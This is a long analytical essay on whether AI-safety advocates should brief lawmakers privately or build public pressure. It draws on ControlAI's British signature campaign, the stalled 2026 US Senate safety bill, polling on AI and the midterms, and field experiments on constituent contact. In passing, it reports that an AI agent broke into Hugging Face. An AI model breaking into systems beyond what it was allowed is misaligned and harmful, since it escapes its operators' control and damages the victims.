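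The critic's larger objection was that nobody corrects bad insider work. A campaigner who publishes a foolish demand will hear about it within hours, but an adviser who gives a minister foolish advice in private may never find out it was foolish. If only three or four people matter, every other advocate can lose access because of that mistake. Trusted advisers also have a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. Charbel-Raphael recognises that advisers risk becoming sycophants and says that at some point they have to explain what they really believe.

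Some advocates put off telling officials about the risks of AI for a long time. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had publicly called for red lines on AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation that did not name a single risk. They worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA spent two weeks pushing to include the risks, then submitted its own text instead. If officials agree to a request without hearing the reason for it, their agreement is weak evidence that they are receptive to that reason, and they may drop the measure as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

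Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI makes a related criticism of Charbel-Raphael, who judges his work partly by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Officials mostly cite language already within the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without seeming unreasonable. An adviser can therefore collect citations for years by recommending what governments were already ready to say. The examples from UNESCO and the G7 don't refute Alfour, since a report and a questionnaire leave companies free to carry on as before. They are good evidence that officials will accept modest measures from people they trust, but almost no evidence about whether officials would accept a pause.

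### What happened when ControlAI asked for signatures

Briefing campaigns allow a better test, because anyone can count signatures. ControlAI asks British lawmakers to endorse a short statement. Signatories repeat the warning from scientists and AI executives about extinction, agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and call on Britain to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI's lead adviser, García Martínez, recalls that when the group first showed the text to a number of MPs and parliamentary staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

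By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed on to ControlAI's campaign. According to lgonza and a co-author, this took about three full-time advisers 16 months. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they came to a meeting signed. The two writers also compared these results with those of eight other British campaigns. They have ties to ControlAI, so their conclusions deserve some checking.

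| Campaign | Backing it won | Time taken | Staff working on politicians | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 | private briefings |
| Zero Hour (climate) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 | pressure from constituents |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | public pressure and local referendums |
| Conservative Environment Network | over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | building a network of MPs |
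| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | open letters |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | online pledge |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters' pledges | 12 months | unknown | door-knocking |
| Results UK (global poverty) | over 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 | running those groups |
| The Big Ask (climate) | 412 MPs on a parliamentary motion | 3.5 years | 10–20 | mass letter-writing |

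lgonza ranks ControlAI among the fastest, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. But only 93 of its signatories sit at Westminster, and they divide almost equally between elected MPs and members of the House of Lords. The other 32 belong to the devolved legislatures. That leaves about 47 MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years, which is also 35 a year, and the People's Pledge managed 87. García Martínez dates the first requests for signatures to September 2024, which would stretch ControlAI's campaign to 20 months and cut its overall rate to about 75 a year.

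The staffing figures also don't clearly favour private briefings. ControlAI gained about 31 supporters a year for each adviser, while Zero Hour gained between 22 and 45 on lgonza's own numbers. Zero Hour had 75,000 registered supporters, though, and started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, whereas ControlAI began with no contacts and a subject that many MPs had never considered. Keeping pace under those conditions is impressive, but it doesn't show that briefings work better than public pressure.

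The 48.5% figure applies only to politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they are unlikely to be typical, since MPs who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI can decline the invitation. By February 2026 García Martínez had given introductory briefings to roughly 59 MPs or their offices, about one in eleven. If only a tenth of the remaining MPs would sign after a briefing, which is a guess, ControlAI would end up with around 90 signatures in a House of Commons of 650. The real figure could be higher, because recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, who began introducing their colleagues. García Martínez also found that a lawmaker's party made less difference to a meeting than things like a background in computer science or a child who works in technology, so party affiliation does not obviously limit how many MPs ControlAI could recruit.

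Public advocacy does badly in the same data. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers, and lgonza credits those emails with five to ten signatures. However, that is only about 15 emails for each MP, and García Martínez thinks they made the issue more salient to MPs just as they were seeing trusted colleagues sign up. If an MP read three emails from constituents, accepted a meeting because of them and then signed, lgonza would probably have credited the meeting. So the figure suggests that a small number of emails does little by itself, but it doesn't show what a much larger number would do.

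It is also unclear how much signatories have agreed to. The statement mentions neither a pause nor a ban, and it asks the government to deliver something it has already promised. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, said in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI, as well as guardrails and formal recognition of the threat. A government could do much of that while speeding up AI development. Some supporters want more. Several MPs called for a prohibition in December 2025, and more than 70 MPs and peers later asked the prime minister to support the superintelligence bill.

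ControlAI has had similar success in Canada, where one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* credits this work with prompting a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. In Washington, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices over a similar period, with slightly more than one full-time employee. American lawmakers are harder to meet in person, and staff who agree with ControlAI still have to persuade the lawmakers they work for.

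### How many politicians have heard the argument?

Charbel-Raphael (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He sorts policymakers by conviction:

- At Level 0, they know that serious people think there is a big problem.
- At Level 1, they are convinced that AI threatens human survival.
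- At Level 2, they actively push for measures to prevent that.
- At Level 3, they keep pushing even when it costs them something or leaves them isolated.

At least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had not reached Level 0. National legislatures are somewhat further along. Forty current members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks). He puts those discussions at Level 0 or 1 and counts roughly three members at Level 3, giving Senators Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders as examples.

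These are one man's estimates, and he acknowledges that he runs an organisation that exists to hold the missing conversations. He also reports that the number of members discussing the subject has doubled every five and a half months from a handful in early 2023, which looks wrong. Growing from five to 40 by mid-2026 takes only three doublings, or about one a year.

The count at Level 3 has probably risen since he made it in July. Greg Casar has co-written a ban on superintelligence, and Elissa Slotkin has called for an immediate pause. Both are Democrats opposing a president who dislikes AI regulation, so it is hard to say what they risk by taking these positions. Hawley, a Republican, proposed mandatory testing of advanced models against the wishes of his own party's administration, which is a clearer sign of conviction.

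If officials ignore the danger because nobody has told them about it, they may still be receptive. In that case insiders can do a great deal, and governments' poor record so far is weak evidence of how they would respond once informed. But some officials have heard the argument and dismissed it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said after the 2026 summit in Delhi that international policy circles consider talk of AGI impolite and regard the idea as an American imperial project. In Charbel-Raphael's meetings after Anthropic announced its hacking-capable model Mythos, French officials took cyberattacks more seriously, but their concern went no further, and some asked whether it was all hype.

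He also doesn't expect much from a single meeting. In one well-known study, ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly from "somewhat opposed" to "slightly less opposed". He concludes that half an hour with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing unless others repeat the message. That is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's signing rate of nearly one in two. The politicians who accept its invitations may already half agree, or they may be able to sign the statement without changing their minds much. Either would make the signatures easier to win and weaker evidence of how those politicians would vote.

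Some lawmakers engage with information about AI policy that they did not request. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. They varied the message at random and tracked who followed the links or signed up for a webinar. Legislators engaged more with a story about AI than with a control message, and expert information worked about as well as the story. But the experiment took place before ChatGPT, and clicking a link does not commit a legislator to supporting any measure.

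*Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (Sophia Hatz and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Most supported government oversight of AI, and support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys. Many also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. These officials would not vote on a federal licensing law, and they risk little by supporting oversight in general.

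### From agreeing to acting

A parliamentarian interrupted one of García Martínez's briefings to ask how to respond, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Congress had a similar problem in September 2026, when many members said they wanted to act but few agreed on how.

Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was already drafting an AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Heads of AI companies had also asked for more government oversight. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that the bill was the only one with a chance before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it the following week. AI companies and advocacy groups were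 commenting on an unpublished draft.

The draft would require much more than paperwork. Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and that the bill would override state AI laws. Private negotiation between the parties had thus produced an ambitious measure, which the most powerful member of the Senate was helping to write. This is better evidence for insider work than any that CeSIA or ControlAI can offer.

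The bipartisan Senate effort on AI safety broke down within three weeks. By 11 September the senators disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". On 16 September *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterms as "essentially shut". By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Meanwhile, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

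Few of the politicians who held up ambitious measures denied that AI was dangerous. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called it "serious" and said that companies were free to slow themselves down, but he ruled out a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. His Democratic counterpart, Hakeem Jeffries, demanded "decisive congressional action immediately". But NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. The parties also disagreed over whether a federal law should override state laws, and explaining the risk of extinction does not help settle that dispute.

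ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that lawmakers in both parties agree AI needs more guardrails, but that even narrow attempts to add them have collapsed. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safe, but little came of it. Rick Scott, a Republican senator, pointed out that Congress had not managed to pass a budget either: "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

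An advocate of insider work could fairly call this a harsh test. The senators had days before Congress left to campaign, and the president opposed them. The Democratic Congress that meets in January may do better. But the September talks undermine the idea that explanation is the main thing missing. Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune did not need another briefing on why AI might be dangerous. They needed agreement on the details, time on the Senate floor and a reason for reluctant colleagues to defy Trump. Charbel-Raphael himself separates persuading policymakers from making inaction costly to them through public salience, and says both matter. (The talks are no proof that public pressure would have supplied the reason. Much of the alarm that month came from the industry, and nobody ran a mass campaign for the Klobuchar bill.)

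Many politicians will listen to concerns about AI, including some whom campaigners might not expect. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked a panel of experts whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. Each step beyond listening is harder for a politician. In Britain, about half of those who come to a meeting will also sign a statement.

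Far fewer lawmakers have put their names to legal text than to ControlAI's statement. The British amendment on emergency shutdown powers in March 2026 had 11 co-sponsors, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. Even if all 11 had signed the statement, they would make up only about a quarter of the MPs who had signed it by May, though the organisers may not have asked the other signatories to co-sponsor the amendment.

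Hardly any lawmakers have had to vote on an ambitious bill. Talks on the Klobuchar bill stalled before the senators introduced it, so their colleagues did not have to choose between it and the president, their party's leaders or their donors. So far, receptive lawmakers have been willing to listen and often to sign, and a few are prepared to sponsor an ambitious bill. No one yet knows whether a majority would vote for one against serious opposition, and advocates of public pressure expect voters to make the difference in that vote.

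## How much does the public care about AI rules?

Voters can tip a close vote on an ambitious AI bill only if some of them care enough to reward or punish a politician over it. American pollsters find large majorities for AI rules almost regardless of how they word the question, but AI comes close to last when they ask what decided people's votes.

### What people tell pollsters

AP-NORC, a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay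 and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly fewer than half gave competing with China that much importance, though House Speaker Mike Johnson cited it as his reason for ruling out a moratorium.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, similarly found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, pointed out that people worried much more about other people using AI to do harm. The poll also found that 91% wanted safety guardrails and 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies, as Newsweek reported.

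Some of the worry in these polls may fade, because they came out during or just after a month in which a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning and heads of AI companies asked for more oversight. But support for rules was already high in late 2025, when The Up and Up, a newsletter about young Americans, cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of respondents wanted the government to put safety and data-security rules first, even if that meant slower progress in AI.

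The public is less supportive of stopping AI. A YouGov poll found majority support for a pause in 2023, but in September 2026 Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A CNBC poll in October 2026 asked whether companies should pause advanced AI or keep developing it while Congress works on regulations. Among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, 27% favoured a pause and nearly 55% wanted companies to continue, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). An ambitious federal law needs the votes of some Republican senators, who have little reason to back a pause when Trump's most loyal voters oppose it by this margin.

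### Why high support settles little

"Guardrails" is a vague term, so one person in the 91% may want age limits for chatbots while another wants a ban on superintelligence. AIPI, a think tank that favours AI regulation, offered voters a choice between regulatory guardrails and no regulation in *New Polling*. In toss-up House districts, 81% chose guardrails and 8% chose no regulation. A lawmaker who voted for a transparency law but against licensing could claim to have done what all of those 81% wanted.

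People also agree to things in surveys that they would resist in practice. In surveys by the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies social change, almost half of American adults appeared to support a ban on factory farming. Yet most Americans eat meat from factory farms, and a ban would make meat scarcer and more expensive. When other researchers repeated the work, they found support close to 15%, about two-thirds lower. If support for an AI pause shrank by the same proportion, a 60% majority would fall to about 20%.

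The drop would probably be smaller for AI. People who eat meat every day have a personal reason to oppose a ban on factory farming once they think about it, whereas a pause on new models would let people keep the AI tools they already have. Respondents may also feel that they ought to condemn factory farming, but survey researchers who checked briefly for such pressure in answers about an AI pause found none. The farming surveys are a reason to distrust high support measured by a single question, but a weaker reason to think that the public secretly opposes AI rules.

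### Making people choose

A better test is to make respondents give something up. Political scientists often do this with a conjoint study, in which they show each person pairs of invented proposals and ask which one they prefer. The researchers pick the features of each proposal at random, so they can work out how much each feature raises or lowers a proposal's chances of being chosen.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint study in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, about 2,000 of them in the United States. Respondents judged proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

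Proposals that aimed at safety beat those that aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. In many pairs both proposals had the same aim, so where the aims differed, safety probably won about 60% of the time, a clear majority but far below 91%. The choice between governments and firms and the choice between national and international rules each mattered only about a quarter as much. Americans were among those who cared most about safety. They also preferred government control to self-regulation but had no clear preference for international rules, which is awkward for campaigners who want a treaty.

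Lundgren and Tallberg also asked respondents to rate each proposal from 1 to 7, and even the less popular ones scored above the midpoint. The public would apparently accept AI rules of almost any kind. That makes it easier to pass a law but harder to insist on a strong one, since few people would be angry about a weak one.

These preferences varied with social position but not with left-right ideology. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else. Legislators and their advisers mostly come from that group. If they share its views, advocates who lobby them directly will find them more sceptical than the public, and public pressure would push policy towards safety.

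None of the proposals mentioned superintelligence or a halt to development, so the study can't show whether people would choose an ambitious measure over a modest one. It also can't show whether that choice would change anyone's vote.

### How many people vote on AI?

Pollsters can best measure how much people care about an issue by asking them to name the most important problem, because naming one issue means leaving out the rest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

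AI was still low among voters' priorities at the midterms. In an NBC News poll in October 2026, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue (Reason, 2026, *It was a data center election after all*). In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, AI ranked last among the options, with 1% saying it drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In a poll of 3,000 midterm voters, the cost of living motivated people most, and healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also mattered (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026, *The Receipts*).

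Yet in NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares that result with others from the same few weeks. The AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 people (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026), had a narrower question and a lower figure. The polling firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters on 29 October and got three different figures from three questions.

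| Poll | What it measured | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half of sample | candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | the same influence, after first asking whether there was any | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | about 25% |
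| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were crucial | 23% |
| NBC, October | AI data centres were the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot | data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% |

The large numbers come from questions that let people call any number of issues important. In NBC's exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. AI and data centres came last of these five issues, at 56%. The shares add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five as crucial or major.

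An experiment by TrueDot shows how much the wording matters. TrueDot split its sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. The share reporting an influence was 57% in the first half and 33% in the second. NBC's question resembles the first version, and if its 56% was inflated as much, the true figure would be about a third. OpenAI paid for the survey and may have preferred a low number, but that cannot explain a gap between two random halves of one sample. NBC's own October poll also found 3%.

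The exit poll also combined two subjects in one question, so someone whose electricity bill had doubled and someone who feared human extinction would both have said yes. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. In CNBC's poll, 40% of MAGA supporters opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home, but only 27% wanted a pause on advanced AI, so at least some of those opponents must want the data centre built elsewhere and AI development to continue.

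Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, makes the best case for taking the issue seriously. Hardly anyone would have named data centres as their top issue in 2024, so 3% is a big rise. Many voters who named the cost of living were also thinking of electricity prices, which they blame partly on data centres. Both points are fair, but they show that electricity has become a voting issue, and a cheaper tariff can satisfy voters who are worried about their bills.

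Perhaps a third of voters gave AI or data centres some weight in their 2026 vote, and a few percent treated them as the most important issue. The share who voted because of the risk of losing control of AI must be smaller, and no pollster seems to have measured it.

Voters can strongly favour regulating AI even when it isn't one of their main concerns. After the election, Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on. According to Mills, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician is unlikely to lose votes by attacking AI companies, though she may not gain many.

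Voters who do care may not know which party to choose. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI and found that the average Republican and the average Democrat were close on safety and regulation, and far apart only on data centres.

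### Which worries people would act on

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI would do most to get people to act, for example by writing to a politician or adding their name to a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (human extinction or something comparable). On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling.

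This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well, and more consistently than any other theme. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, and its highest rank was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

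Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate compound growth, and engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Polls on data centres show a similar effect of distance. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

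*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample. It affected both public opinion and policy, although its subject was as deadly as any AI scenario. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of their own cities. That fits their theory, but it also means that fear of death alone doesn't stop people from listening. If extinction messages depend on such experience, they should work better after an alarming incident. The message test took place nine months before an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, so it may already be out of date.

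The test also measured less than its conclusions suggest. Respondents only compared messages with one another, and nobody signed a petition or phoned a representative, so the ranking doesn't show how many people each theme would move to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own risk of losing one to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. The winning theme may therefore produce strong feelings but little political action. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a better writer might have improved the score for existential risk.

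Even so, the result is bad news for campaigns about extinction. The extinction message lost in nearly every group. Trippenbach and colleagues had reason to hope for a different result, since they say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

### Can campaigns make people care more?

The doorstep conversations that Charbel-Raphael cites are an example of deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens at length and exchanges personal stories with the other person. They had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. If half of voters supported a measure, having these conversations with every voter would raise support to about 53%.

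That is about three new supporters for every 100 conversations. A volunteer who managed four conversations an hour, including walking time, would need about eight hours to gain each supporter. This would be worthwhile in a referendum decided by a few thousand votes, but no small organisation could change a whole country's opinion that way. Advertisements cost far less per person but give people no chance to talk, so campaigners should not expect them to have a larger effect on each person.

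The canvassing study was not about AI, so its figure could be too low or too high here. Most people have no party line to defend on AI safety, which should make them easier to persuade. But most already want safety rules, and someone whose attitude shifts slightly may still not remember the issue on election day.

Direct attempts to draw public attention to AI have a poor record. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023 and the British safety summit that followed. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. News of his death seems to have raised public interest more than two years of warnings from eminent scientists did. Searches are a crude measure, though,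 since people can worry about something without looking it up.

Public concern about an issue can rise quickly, as it did with data centres, which went from a minor issue to a major one in about a year. Residents could see the sites, expected to pay for them and could complain to a local council. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where public preferences have shifted sharply after major events. Concern about extinction may be shifting in the same way. Polls up to 2025 typically found that about 60% of people worried about losing control of AI, and in 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival. The questions differ, so the rise is uncertain. If it is real, the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from inside AI companies are more likely causes than any campaign, because they reached far more people.

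### Campaigning on the risk of extinction

Most people share the fear that AI could cause extinction when a pollster raises it, but few rank it first, and it is the least persuasive reason to act. This is awkward for advocates who want a pause or a ban because of that fear. More advertising about AI's dangers would mainly tell people something they already accept.

Advocates could instead try to organise the people who already agree. If 1% of the Americans who, going by Quinnipiac's poll, are concerned about human survival phoned Congress once, they would make about 1.8 million calls, or some 4,000 for each member of the House. By comparison, ControlAI's British subscribers sent about 15 emails per MP. Getting 1% of worried people to call is a very different task from changing the opinions of the other 99%. An average across the whole public, like the one in the message test, is a poor guide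 to which messages would prompt calls, because a message that bored most people but spurred 1% to act would score badly.

Wording might help too. Eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI "under human control", about as many as want it to protect workers. That phrase describes the purpose of a ban on superintelligence without making people picture their own death. It is not known whether the phrase would also make people act, but testing this would be cheap. Messages about weapons of mass destruction might also work, since they did best among Trump voters, the group that most dislikes a pause. A law that lets the government block any model that could help to build a biological weapon would require testing before release, and the same tests could be used to check for signs that a model might escape control.

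Campaigning on jobs or children would probably attract more people, but they may then demand laws about jobs and children. The choice of measure also matters. Americans told CBS that they wanted to slow AI without stopping it, and a conditional pause fits that view better than a permanent ban. A ban goes further than most people say they want, and few of them vote on the danger it is meant to address.

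## Does public pressure change what governments do?

Political scientists have tested whether phone calls from the public change legislators' votes, mostly in American state legislatures. Nobody seems to have tested this on an AI bill.

Comparing lawmakers who hear from many voters with lawmakers who hear from few doesn't show whether pressure works, because people often write to politicians who already sympathise and march in places where opinion is already moving. The better studies rely on chance. Some researchers randomly choose which lawmakers will hear from voters. Others compare places where something arbitrary, such as the weather, made a protest bigger or smaller.

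### Telling lawmakers what voters think

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's governor put spending proposals to a special session of the legislature. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. The legislators who received the results were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wished.

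The experiment's original finding stands, but only for legislators who got the results themselves. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) reanalysed the experiment and concluded that its full effect was nearly twice as large, because legislators seemed to pass the results on to like-minded colleagues. He withdrew that conclusion in a correction after finding a coding error (Coppock, 2016).

These legislators learned a fact that many of them evidently hadn't known, but nobody pressed them to act on it. An adviser could supply the same kind of fact in a private memo, as Charbel-Raphael does with his French poll on red lines. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lawmakers care about public opinion, but weaker evidence that informing them takes a campaign.

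Lawmakers may also ignore the information. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look at accurate data on what their constituents thought. Only 11% of offices did so in one experiment and 2.3% in the other, and they found that looking at the data did not make legislators' judgements of their constituents' opinions more accurate. The New Mexico results concerned proposals about to come to a vote, which probably gave legislators more reason to read the results.

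Many politicians have something to learn about their constituents' opinions. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) compared American politicians' and candidates' guesses about local opinion with estimates of actual opinion, using 3,765 survey responses from 2012 and 2014. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, by over 20 percentage points on issues such as gun control. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed their constituents opposed it by three to one.

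Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians judge opinion partly by who contacts them. In 2008 Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their representative's office. In 2009 one group associated with the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, advised supporters to pack town-hall meetings so that representatives would feel that most people opposed President Obama's agenda. Advocates and AI companies can both organise letters to lawmakers about AI. Such letters could correct a lawmaker who underrates public concern, or mislead one about how many people base their vote on the issue.

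Lawmakers may well underestimate how much voters want AI rules, though nobody seems to have asked lawmakers what they think voters want. In Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, a researcher tells Matt Grossmann that elites tend to assume the public shares their own views, and that he found less sign of a general conservative bias. Lundgren and Tallberg found that well-paid professionals put less weight on AI safety than other people do, so lawmakers who assume voters think like them would underestimate support for AI rules. The many polls in 2026 should have corrected some lawmakers' estimates.

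### Phone calls before a vote

A better test of campaigning comes from Michigan, where a coalition sought a law in 2011 requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes an experiment that Bergan and Rick Cole built into the coalition's campaign. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned each legislator either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65. Legislators assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

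Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22, though the experiment was too small to rule out a difference. The researchers also could not detect any difference between the parties, or between safe and competitive districts. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from voters so rarely on most issues that a few calls are enough to influence them.

*Writing Your Representatives*, a review on the EA Forum, reports that in an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, about three emails per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 points. This large effect is less surprising given that a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. A member of the US House represents around 760,000, so the same number of emails per constituent would be about 760. Congressional offices may get some 3,000 messages a week, so 760 would be about a quarter of a week's messages.

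*Writing Your Representatives* also estimates that changing the outcome of a vote would take about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress (plausible range 0.8 million to 17 million). Changing one outcome in Congress would cost about $58 million if volunteers' time is included. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would spend that much on lobbying in about two years at their rate for the third quarter of 2026.

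This estimate is shaky. It assumes every message has the same small effect, although extra calls made no detectable difference in Michigan, and its author warns against applying it to giant campaigns. If lawmakers respond only when contact rises above some threshold, a well-aimed campaign could cost far less than $58 million, while a badly aimed one could spend all of it without reaching the threshold in any district. Nobody knows where that threshold would lie for a member of Congress.

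Insider work has even less experimental support. *Writing Your Representatives* cites four field experiments in which Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with professional lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbying had no significant effect on legislators' positions. However, only three lobbyists took part, and they met legislators once or twice, whereas most people in politics think lobbying works through relationships that take years to build. If the Michigan experiment is too small and too local to rely on, claims that private meetings work better call for at least as much caution.

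### Rain and the Tea Party

On 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline, the Tea Party held more than 500 rallies across the United States. An estimated 440,000 to 810,000 people attended. Large rallies probably took place where voters were already angry, so a later swing to the Republicans there would not show that the rallies caused it.

*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses rainfall to separate the effect of Tea Party rallies from that of local politics. Suppose two districts have the same voting record and the same chance of rain in mid-April, but on the day of the rallies it rains in only one of them, and some people there stay at home. The rain has nothing to do with local politics, so which district gets the bigger rally is effectively random. If the dry district later moves further to the right, the bigger rally is the most likely cause.

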